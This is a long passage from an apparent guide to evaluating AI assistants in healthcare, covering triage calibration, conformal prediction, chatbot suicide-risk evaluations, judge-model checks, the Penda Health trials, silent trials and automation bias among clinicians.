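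A search finds obvious emergencies more easily than less obvious ones, so clinicians should also label a random sample of the messages it didn't pick. Suppose the search finds 272 emergencies and leaves 14,000 messages. Clinicians read 1,000 of those at random and find two more emergencies, which suggests that there are about 28 among the 14,000. If the assistant catches 265 of the 272 but only one of the two, its sensitivity on the emergencies the search found is 265/272, or 97%. Each of the two in the sample stands for 14 emergencies, so the estimate for all emergencies is (265 + 14) / 300, or 93%. That estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on two messages, but leaving them out would predictably make the sensitivity look too high.

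Enrichment also makes alarms look more reliable than they will be. Suppose the test set has 300 emergencies among 1,000 messages, and the assistant catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 6% of the other messages. Then 285 of its 327 alarms are correct, or 87%. In a normal year's 10,000 messages, 100 of them emergencies, the same assistant would raise 689 alarms and only 95 would be correct, or 14%, which is the figure the nurses should be given.

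### Measuring calibration

The clinic planned to have the assistant estimate the probability of an emergency and to refer any patient whose estimate was above 2%. Some providers report the probability that the model assigns to each possible label. With others, the clinic has to ask the model for an estimate. Either way, the clinic should check the estimates by grouping messages with similar estimates and counting how many in each group were emergencies. The table shows invented results for a year's messages.

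| Estimated probability of an emergency | Messages | Average estimate | Actual rate | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 9,000 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 45 |
| 2% to 20% | 900 | 5% | 3% | 27 |
| Above 20% | 100 | 40% | 28% | 28 |

A common summary is the expected calibration error:

error = Σ (share of messages in the group) × |average estimate − actual rate|

Here, 45 of the 100 emergencies fall below the threshold for referral, even though the average error, weighted by each group's share of messages, is only 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 12, or about 0.6 percentage points. The average is small because nine in ten messages are in the bottom group, where the error is 0.3 points. The clinic should look at the errors in the groups near its threshold instead.

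Good calibration isn't enough either. An assistant that gave every message a 1% chance of being an emergency would be perfectly calibrated at this clinic but would never refer anyone.

If the estimates are consistently too low or too high, the clinic can correct them with a formula such as

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the assistant's estimate, p′ is the corrected one, and staff fit a and b to the development set. In an enriched set they also have to adjust for how common emergencies really are. If emergencies make up 30% of the set but 1% of real messages, an estimate of 30% from that set corresponds to about 1% in use. The correction changes the numbers but normally leaves the messages in the same order. It can't help with an emergency that the assistant ranks below thousands of routine messages.

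### When the assistant should give no label

The clinic can also let the assistant abstain, passing a message to the nurse without a label when its confidence is too low. The share of messages it labels is its coverage. Raising the confidence threshold usually reduces both coverage and errors, as in this invented test on 1,000 messages.

| Confidence needed | Messages labelled | Wrong labels | Error rate among labelled messages |
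|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% |
| 80% | 850 | 26 | 3.1% |
| 95% | 600 | 9 | 1.5% |
| 99% | 250 | 3 | 1.2% |

The first increases in the confidence threshold avoid the most wrong labels per message left unlabelled. An 80% threshold leaves 150 messages unlabelled and avoids 34 wrong labels, or about one for every four messages. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% leaves another 350 unlabelled and avoids only six more wrong labels. The assistant assigns very high confidence to the last three errors, so no practical threshold will remove them.

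If a wrong label does L times as much harm as withholding one, and the assistant's confidence c is well calibrated, the clinic should withhold the label when

(1 − c) × L > 1, which means c < 1 − 1/L

With L at 20, the threshold is 95%. This threshold treats all wrong labels as equally bad. A message with a 97% chance of being routine and a 3% chance of being an emergency would pass it and get the label "routine", even though 3% is above the level at which the clinic refers patients. The clinic therefore has to apply the rule for emergencies first, and can then apply the confidence threshold to the remaining messages.

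Someone also has to read the unlabelled messages. If 400 in every 1,000 go to the top of the nurse's list, the nurse will take longer to reach the emergencies that the assistant found. The clinic should also check which patients sent them. If the assistant leaves most messages from patients with limited English unlabelled, its error figures will look fair even though those patients get little benefit from it.

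### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The assistant returns a set of possible labels, and the clinic chooses how often that set may leave out the correct one. It works like this:

1. Take n labelled messages that played no part in choosing the instructions or settings.
2. Give each one a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the assistant assigned to the correct label.
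3. Put the scores in ascending order and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the clinic will accept. Call this score q.
4. For each new message, return every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 199 messages and α at 5%, q is the 190th score. If q is 0.93, the assistant returns every label to which it gives a probability of at least 7%. For a message it rates 80% routine, 15% same-day and 5% emergency, the nurse sees "routine or same-day".

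On average, the set will contain the correct label at least 95% of the time. This holds however bad the model is, because a worse model returns larger sets. But the average is taken over all messages, and only 1% of them are emergencies, so the assistant could leave "emergency" out of the set for every emergency and still meet the guarantee.

The clinic can fix this by using only emergencies in the first step. With 300 of them and α at 2%, q is the 295th score, and the method guarantees that the assistant will flag at least 98% of future emergencies on average. The result depends on which 300 emergencies are used, so the true figure for this clinic could plausibly be between 96% and 99%. The method also puts no limit on false alarms. If the assistant is poor at recognising emergencies, it may have to flag half of all messages to reach 98%, and the nurses would then do better to read all the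 messages in order.

The guarantee also depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which roughly means that the new messages come from the same source as the old ones and couldn't be told apart from them if shuffled together. A heatwave or a new message form could break this assumption. So could a sample enriched with emergencies found by keyword search, because the guarantee would then apply only to emergencies of that kind. "Correct" here means the label the clinicians chose, which may be wrong.

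### Changing details that shouldn't matter

Before the clinic swaps names or rewords messages, it should run each test message several times unchanged. Suppose the label changes in 4% of identical repeats and in 5% of pairs that differ only in the name. Most of the changes in the pairs are then variation between runs, but without the repeats the clinic would have attributed them all to the names.

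The direction of the changes also matters. Suppose staff test 500 pairs of messages, swapping a name common in one ethnic group for one common in another, and the label changes in 30 pairs. If 15 changes are towards more urgent and 15 towards less, the assistant is unstable but not obviously biased. A split of 22 in one direction and eight in the other, or anything more uneven, would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

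When a model replies in free text, people have to judge how much its replies differ. CHAI recommends a method by Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude, who gave models psychiatric cases in three versions. One didn't mention the patient's race, one implied it through a name and one stated it. Raters scored how far each answer departed from the answer to the version that didn't mention race, from 0 for minimal difference to 3 for a racist response. They ignored whether the answer was correct. The average score was 1.37 when a name implied the patient's race and 1.93 when the case stated it. A university that copies this test should also have its raters score pairs of replies to identical prompts, to learn how much difference to expect by chance.

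CHAI also suggests grouping crisis messages that mean the same thing and checking whether the chatbot's safety advice varies within a group. A clinician should write or approve the rewordings, because a counsellor might respond differently to messages as similar as "I can't go on" and "I can't go on like this".

Swapping details is efficient because each message serves as its own comparison, but changing the name on a fluent message won't show whether the assistant understands a patient writing in her third language. The clinic needs real messages from each group to test how the assistant handles the way people really write. If 30 of its 300 emergencies come from patients with limited English and the assistant misses none of them, its true miss rate for that group could still be about 10%. The clinic's limit for the gap between groups is 2 percentage points, so it should look for extra cases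 from smaller groups or admit that it can't yet tell whether the assistant meets that limit.

### Simulated conversations for the support chatbot

The university needs to test its chatbot in whole conversations rather than on a list of old messages, because what a student writes next depends on the chatbot's last reply. Belli and colleagues, most of whom work for Spring Health, a mental health company, considered having people play users at risk but rejected this as ethically difficult, expensive and slow. Their evaluation, VERA-MH, uses a language model to play the user.

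Belli and colleagues wrote 100 personas with the help of clinicians. Thirty have a high risk of suicide, 30 a medium risk, 30 a low risk and ten none. The personas also differ in age, what has recently gone wrong for them and how openly they talk about it. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations of up to 30 turns each for every persona. They instruct the simulated users to leave if the chatbot seems to have nothing more to offer, and many do, apparently in frustration.

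Another model, the judge, then rates five things:

- whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk
- whether it asked about them directly
- whether it guided the user to human care
- whether it was supportive without endorsing harmful beliefs
- whether it kept within the limits of an AI system.

The judge rates each one as best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, or high potential for harm, unless the conversation contained no sign of risk. To reach a rating, it answers up to 35 narrow questions, most of them yes or no, starting with the most serious failures, and moves on as soon as it finds a failure. The university therefore learns which failure produced a bad rating, but not how many others the conversation contained. In May 2026 a full evaluation of one chatbot cost about $220, so the university can afford to repeat it.

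According to CHAI, most models do well at detecting risk but much worse at confirming it and guiding the user to human care. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), an earlier trial of the method, found the same weakness. In half of 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5.0 and Gemini 3 Pro, the judge found high potential for harm because the chatbot hadn't established whether the user was suicidal or unsafe.

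The university would need to adapt the test. The personas reflect people in the United States, and the evaluation exists only in English. Belli and colleagues left race out to keep the model playing the user from falling back on stereotypes, so the university has to test for racial differences separately. The ten personas without risk produce only 20 conversations. Even if none contains a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be 14%, so the university should add many ordinary conversations about deadlines and flatmates.

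It should also have counsellors read some of the simulated students' messages. In Bentley and colleagues' trial, clinicians rated the simulated users an average of 3.4 out of 5 for how realistically they presented their problems but 2.9 for how they communicated, and complained mainly of repetition. The users' openness matched their instructions in only 36.5% of ratings. That trial used an earlier set of ten personas. If the mismatch in openness persists, it is a serious problem, because the students who reveal least are the hardest to recognise and a test could easily contain too few of them.

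VERA-MH assesses each conversation separately and considers only the text. If the chatbot is supposed to alert the counselling service, the university has to test those alerts separately. The university also has to check for harm that builds up over weeks. In discussions among developers, clinicians and patient advocates, CHAI (2026) found that dependence and some signs of crisis often emerge only over several chats. The university could run one persona through 12 weekly conversations with the chatbot's memory switched on, and have a counsellor read the series. This would show whether the chatbot encourages a student to withdraw from her seminars, but not whether a real student would.

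The university promised to teach an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy. CHAI also has a measure for this, in which experts score each reply from 0 to 5 for how well it applies the technique. CHAI gives no universal pass mark for most of its measures, so the university still needs to set its own. CHAI's *Wellness Applications* limits the framework to adults, which leaves out some first-year students.

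### Checking the judge against people

A judge model can read 200 conversations in the time a counsellor takes to read a few, but the university has to find out how often it is wrong. Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of their 90 conversations with the same questions as the judge. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works with more than two raters:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

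Agreement (α) was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between GPT-4o as judge and the clinicians' majority view. Both values are above 0.70, the researchers' chosen standard for reliable agreement.

This is a good result, but it averages over every kind of rating, and the university cares most about dangerous responses. When the clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm", the four models that Bentley and colleagues tried as judges gave the same rating 77% to 85% of the time. A judge that misses roughly one serious failure in five can't check the university's 98% pass mark for offering at-risk students a person to talk to, so counsellors will have to read those conversations themselves.

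The rule of three also has to account for replies the judge misses. If the judge catches 80% of replies that endorse a delusion and finds none in 500 conversations, the highest plausible rate is 3 / (500 × 0.8), or 0.75%, instead of 0.6%.

The clinicians aren't a perfect standard either. They disagreed with each other 229 times, most often with one choosing "best practice" and another choosing "high potential for harm". All of them worked for Spring Health, which also developed the test, and Bentley was a member of the CHAI group whose framework recommends the test. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but an independent repeat would be useful.

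Other evidence on models as judges is less encouraging. CHAI describes CounselBench, in which 100 mental health professionals rated answers to real questions from people seeking counselling. Models judging the same answers overrated them and rarely flagged toxic or incorrect content. The judging questions may explain part of the difference, since a narrow one ("Did the chatbot give a crisis line?") leaves less room for leniency than a general quality score. Belli and colleagues found that their sequence of narrow questions made the ratings more consistent.

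Deployers should also check how a supplier defines agreement. Microsoft sells a tool that rates harmful content automatically, and reports a high rate of "approximate matches" with human ratings on self-harm. It counted matches at several tolerances on a scale from 0 to 7. At the loosest, ratings up to two points apart match, so two people picking numbers at random would match 53% of the time. Microsoft tested the tool on 500 single-turn English texts, warns that the results might not hold for longer conversations, and tells customers not to rely on the tool alone.

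To check its own judge, the university should have counsellors read conversations the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose the judge flags 20 of 200 conversations as dangerous and counsellors agree about 18. They also read a random 60 of the other 180 and find two dangerous ones, which suggests about six among the 180. The judge has therefore caught 18 of about 24 dangerous conversations, or 75%. If the counsellors had read only the flagged conversations, they would have thought the judge excellent because 18 of its 20 flags were correct.

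Bentley and colleagues advise against using a model to judge itself or others from the same family because it may favour them, although their own evidence on this is mixed. They suggest combining several judges. Running one judge repeatedly is no substitute, because each of their judges gave nearly the same results across five runs, including for the conversations it got wrong.

### What to test again after a change

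These tests use old messages and simulated students, so they can't show whether a nurse will notice a wrong label on a busy morning or whether a student will ring the counsellor the chatbot suggests. Their results also apply only to the version of the system that the clinic or university tested.

| What changes | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model | Everything, including calibration and the thresholds for abstention |
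| The instructions or the output format | Everything, because a new format can change the labels as much as a new model can |
| The documents that the chatbot quotes | Questions that those documents answer, and every crisis conversation if they contain phone numbers or opening hours |
| The patients or the message form | Calibration, conformal thresholds and results by group, on newly labelled messages |
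| The judge model or its questions | The comparison with counsellors, and the scores of older versions of the chatbot |

To save time after a small correction to the instructions, the clinic might start with the emergencies and a few hundred other messages, and run the rest only if the results have changed. It should still run the full set before the new version goes live. A provider can also change a model without notice. Belli and colleagues point out that even a fixed version number may not prevent this, since the company can alter the software around the model. The clinic should ask for notice in its contract and regularly rerun a small fixed set of messages in case the provider doesn't give it.

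Each repeat also makes the final set a slightly less reliable test, because staff learn which messages the assistant gets wrong and adjust the instructions to fit them. The clinic should keep labelling new messages, move the used test messages into the development set and save the new ones for the next final test.

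## Trials with the people who will use it

A model that does well on old messages or with simulated students can still fail in use, because real people decide what to tell it and what to do with its answer.

### What happened when the public used accurate models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in an Oxford-led experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a response and named the conditions behind their choice.

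The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group produced 600 answers.

When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. For example, if a third of the people using a model named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did.

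Much of the models' knowledge did not come up in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The person added symptoms later in only seven of those.

People also failed to use what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions people gave in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

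Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important clue, so there was a reason for the different advice. But a doctor would have asked the first person how the headache began.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what patients first say and what a model needs to know the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. In a study the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 of 80 patients. The clinic's assistant receives a single message and can't ask anything, so a better model won't find out about a symptom the patient left out. Questions on the message form might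 prompt the patient to mention it.

The wording of a reply can cause trouble too. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives an example in which a dizzy user gets relevant medical information, but the one thing she needs to do, answer a question, comes at the very end.

Bean and colleagues' participants were only acting. A real patient might describe her pain better because she can feel it, or worse because she is frightened. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how large the gap is in real illness.

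### Whether newer models would do better

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people who use them will do better.

The objection is a good reason not to apply the 34.5% figure to current products. A model that asks more questions could recover many of the missing symptoms. In an initial test with 17 scenarios, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that five newer models scored 63.6% on exam-style prompts and 70.1% on messages written in a patient's style. This suggests that informal wording isn't the main obstacle. But the researchers wrote those messages, and nobody had to decide what to do with the replies.

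Testing with people is still necessary despite the objection, because the usual substitutes failed to predict what people would do. Bean and colleagues gave the models exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

They also replaced the participants with simulated ones played by GPT-4o. The simulated users chose the right response 57.3% of the time, more often than real people did. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated users succeeded or all ten failed. A newer model might play a patient more convincingly, but the university should compare its simulated students with real ones before relying on them. Until then, simulated conversations are more useful for rejecting a chatbot than for approving one.

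### Stages of a cautious introduction

A deployer can introduce a model in stages, so that few people depend on it before there is evidence that it helps.

| Stage | What it can detect | Main cost | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Missing inputs, slow answers and accuracy that falls on live messages | Clinicians' time to label messages | Results fall below the pass marks |
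| Small supervised pilot | How nurses use or ignore the labels, and how much work they add | A second nurse who reads every message | The second nurse finds an emergency left waiting because of a label |
| Randomised or stepped introduction | Whether patients fare better or worse | Several clinics, many months and follow-up of patients | An independent safety board finds signs of harm |

*The silent trial*, a paper on testing an AI model silently in a hospital, shows why the first stage matters. The model predicted obstructed kidneys in infants and was not a language model. On the original data it had an AUC of 0.90, meaning it ranked a random obstructed case above a random unobstructed one 90% of the time. On live cases the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they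 corrected for this, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

In its silent trial, the clinic should check whether the list of medicines always arrives, how long each label takes and how many messages fall outside the intended use. Three months would bring about 2,500 messages but only 25 emergencies. Even if the assistant caught all 25, its true miss rate could be about 12%, so a silent trial doesn't replace the larger test on old messages. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI, cites an earlier finding that no formal guidance exists for silent trials, so the clinic will have to write its own plan, including the trial's length.

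In the pilot, two nurses might use the labels for four weeks while another nurse reads every message in order of arrival. Reading about 770 messages at a minute each would take her 13 hours. Eight emergencies among those messages are far too few to measure a benefit, but a pilot can reveal problems that stored messages can't, such as a nurse who never scrolls down to the "routine" messages.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which clinics, nurses or patients get the assistant. In a stepped introduction, every clinic eventually gets it, in random order. This suits an organisation that can't train everyone at once. But more clinics will have the assistant in the later months, when a flu season may also have begun, so researchers have to compare clinics with and without it in the same month.

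### The Penda Health study

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied Penda's tool AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers optional advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can reject the advice.

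Penda's staff reviewed 100 outputs from an earlier version and found no harmful advice. But clinicians had to ask for its advice and did so in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the new version run automatically.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. For the other clinicians, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The study reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know which visits had used AI Consult then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

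| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction after active rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. After active rollout began, clinicians with the tool made a diagnostic error in about 29% of visits instead of 35%, and a treatment error in about 50% instead of 57%. In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

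At first, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in nearly as large a share of visits as clinicians without it, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Both rates were between 35% and 40%. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

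The coaching probably helped, but the software also got faster. During the first month, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the software slowed down when many people used it, so advice arrived after the decision. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Both changes came before the results improved, so the study can't separate their effects.

Some of the improvement in the ratings may reflect better records rather than better care, because physicians judged the notes and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer ones. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write it down would look worse than one whom the software reminded to record it. The raters also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29), though random disagreement would normally hide a benefit rather than create a false one.

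OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician raters, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 researchers worked there. The raters didn't know the group assignments, which limits how far OpenAI's involvement could have influenced the result but doesn't rule out bias in the choice of measures.

Patients' own reports were inconclusive. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients didn't answer.

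### The randomised trial that followed

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult again at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Six family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in.

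Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. The trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure.

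The trial also didn't show that the tool has no effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, and few tools halve failures. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.7% would take roughly 32,000 patients in each group, before allowing for similarities among patients of the same clinician. The researchers report that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

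Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician, Njeri, who credits the tool with catching a child's illness that she would have missed. Her account can be accurate even though the trial found no overall benefit, because such cases may be too rare to change the result. One case also doesn't show how often the tool misleads someone. The physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts and judged 4.2% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

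The control group's care was fairly good by local standards, and most patients in primary care recover anyway, so there was little room to improve a 14-day outcome. Clinicians also had no extra incentive to use the tool, unlike in the earlier study. The notes did improve again. Running the model cost about four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient. That saving would cover the running cost, but not necessarily system maintenance and staff training.

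OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, but the Gates Foundation funded the trial and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

### Which outcomes count

The two Penda studies show why a deployer should choose its main outcome before it sees any results. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* mentions the lack of a significant effect on patients only in the line below its title. The trial supports both statements, but its main question was about the effect on patients.

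Patient satisfaction can be a misleading measure of the quality of care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients probably expected antibiotics and were pleased to get them. A clinic that judged its care by how many patients stayed would have rewarded bad prescribing.

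The main outcome should therefore be something that happened to the person. For the clinic, this might be how soon patients with emergencies got treatment. A service that advises tenants could count how many answered an eviction notice on time and how many kept their homes. Staff can still record whether users liked the tool, since people won't benefit from a tool they refuse to use.

Outcomes like these are often rare and take a long time to collect. If a trial has to use a substitute, such as the quality of notes, the deployer should say what evidence links the substitute to the person's health and keep looking for harm.

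### Trials of wellbeing support

Like a supplier's trial, the university's own trial needs an active comparison group, such as students who chat with a model about films. It also needs to continue after the novelty of the chatbot wears off. Dependence may take a term to develop, so researchers should follow students for at least six months and record seminar attendance, time with friends and use of counselling. They could also withdraw the chatbot for two weeks to see whether students turn to other people or feel worse.

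A trial can overstate a chatbot's benefit if it counts only the students who keep answering. Suppose 100 students start using the chatbot. After three months, the 70 who reply to the survey have improved by five points on average, while the 30 who don't reply have worsened by an average of four. The survey results would show a gain of five points, but the true average is (70 × 5 − 30 × 4) / 100, or 2.3. The university should agree in advance on how to contact students who stop answering and check that they are safe.

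Researchers should count harm separately from the average score. A chatbot that slightly cheers up 990 students and encourages ten to hurt themselves could have a good average. If staff monitor the conversations, as they did in the Therabot trial, researchers should count each intervention as a failure of the software, even if the student comes to no harm.

### Consent and ethics review

An ethics committee should review the plan before any live stage, including the silent one. Bean and colleagues obtained informed consent from every participant, which was easy because none of them were ill. For the first Penda study, the committee accepted the general consent form that patients already signed, and the researchers excluded the 22% of eligible visits where patients hadn't agreed to it. Agweyu and colleagues asked patients for written consent before the consultation and told them that clinicians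 would use an AI tool.

Their trial left out anyone who needed immediate emergency care. That was reasonable, but the result therefore provides little evidence about emergencies, which are the clinic's main concern. Someone with chest pain shouldn't have to read a consent form before she can send a message. The clinic could ask the committee whether a notice on the message form and an easy way to opt out would be enough.

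In a silent trial, the software may record a warning that nobody sees. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that this complicates consent. In the first Penda study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which AI Consult had silently recorded several red alerts. An infant in the AI group also died after red alerts, at a time when the software didn't display them reliably. Nobody knows whether either patient would have lived if the clinician had seen the alerts and acted on them.

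The clinic can reduce this risk by having a second clinician check any message that the assistant labelled an emergency and the nurse didn't. If the check happens after the nurse has recorded her own decision, the trial would still measure her unaided judgement, and a patient in danger would get a call. The trial would be slightly less silent, but without the check the clinic would knowingly store warnings about patients it could still help.

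### What a published report should let readers check

Researchers have written reporting standards for different stages of validation. A study that follows one can still be badly designed, but its readers are more likely to notice.

| Stage | Standard | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on stored cases | TRIPOD-LLM | Which version the researchers tested and when, its intended users, and who labelled the cases |
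| Tests of chatbots that give health advice | CHART | Which prompts the researchers used and how they judged the answers |
| First use with real staff and patients | DECIDE-AI | How people used the system, how often they overrode it and what went wrong |
| Randomised trial | CONSORT-AI | Which inputs the system needed, how it fitted into the work, and how researchers handled errors and updates |

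*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) includes a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist, which shows that the clinicians' ratings were part of Microsoft's product development and that nobody updated or fine-tuned the models for the study. Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI and disclosed that a configuration error had briefly given some control clinicians access to AI Consult. No reporting standard was written specifically for silent trials, so a clinic that publishes a silent trial could use TRIPOD-LLM and also report the failures it saw in live use.

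### A trial of the triage assistant

The clinic is too small to run a convincing trial alone, because it would see only about 50 emergencies in six months. Suppose it joins 23 similar clinics. For six months, 12 clinics chosen at random use the assistant and 12 don't. Randomising whole clinics is better than switching the assistant on and off each day, because nurses may learn from it and apply what they learned on the days it is off. At Penda, clinicians with the tool began to avoid the problems that trigger red alerts before the software flagged them.

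All 24 clinics should show patients the same emergency questions on the message form. Otherwise, researchers would credit the assistant with a benefit that a cheap form could provide.

The main outcome could be the share of patients with an emergency who speak to a clinician within 30 minutes. Suppose it is 60% now and the clinics hope for 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, each group needs about

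n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

emergencies, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. This gives 149. Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar waits, so the clinics must multiply the number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, as with the repeated vignettes. With 50 emergencies per clinic and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45 and each group needs about 514. Twelve clinics would supply 600.

If the researchers used only the assistant's labels to decide who had an emergency, they would miss the patients it missed. Clinicians who don't know which group a message came from should read every message that a nurse or the assistant marked as an emergency, every message from a patient who went to hospital within three days, and a random sample of the rest. The researchers can wait until after the trial to run the assistant on the comparison clinics' messages, so that it doesn't produce warnings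 during the trial that no one reads.

The trial should also record other patients' waiting times, outcomes for patients with limited English, and the number of hours the nurses spend. If emergencies move up the queue only because same-day patients wait until evening, the clinics will have to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

This trial would still be too small to settle the most serious question, whether more emergencies are missed. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 emergencies in each group, even before the adjustment for clinics. An independent board with the power to pause the trial should review every missed emergency as it happens, and the clinics should keep counting them after the trial ends. The researchers should also ask the provider to keep the same model available for the full six months. If it can't, they should record the date the model changed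 and report the results before and after that date separately.

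## Making human review effective

Most provider terms allow a high-stakes use if a qualified person reviews the output. A clinic can formally meet that condition with a nurse who approves every label, but her review makes patients safer only if she notices the wrong ones. The clinic therefore needs to test her review as carefully as it tested the model.

### Why reviewers accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. The nurse makes an error of commission if she follows a "routine" label on a message that describes a stroke. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a dangerous combination of medicines because the assistant didn't mention it.

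Reviewers were accepting automated errors before language models existed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart readings in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A clinic therefore can't solve this problem just by having a senior nurse do the review.

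The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that automation bias grows under time pressure and heavy workloads, and that people may become less vigilant when a system is rarely wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found mixed evidence on time pressure in an experiment where pathology experts received AI advice while estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The experts abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice in about 7% of 560 assessments, whether or not they were under time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry.

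Fluent wording is another likely cause, since a model can write "no warning signs, routine follow-up is appropriate" in the same confident tone whether it is right or wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Seeing the model's label before reading the message may matter too. A nurse who opens a message already labelled "routine" may read it looking for confirmation and attribute breathlessness to a cold.

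### A trial with deliberately flawed advice

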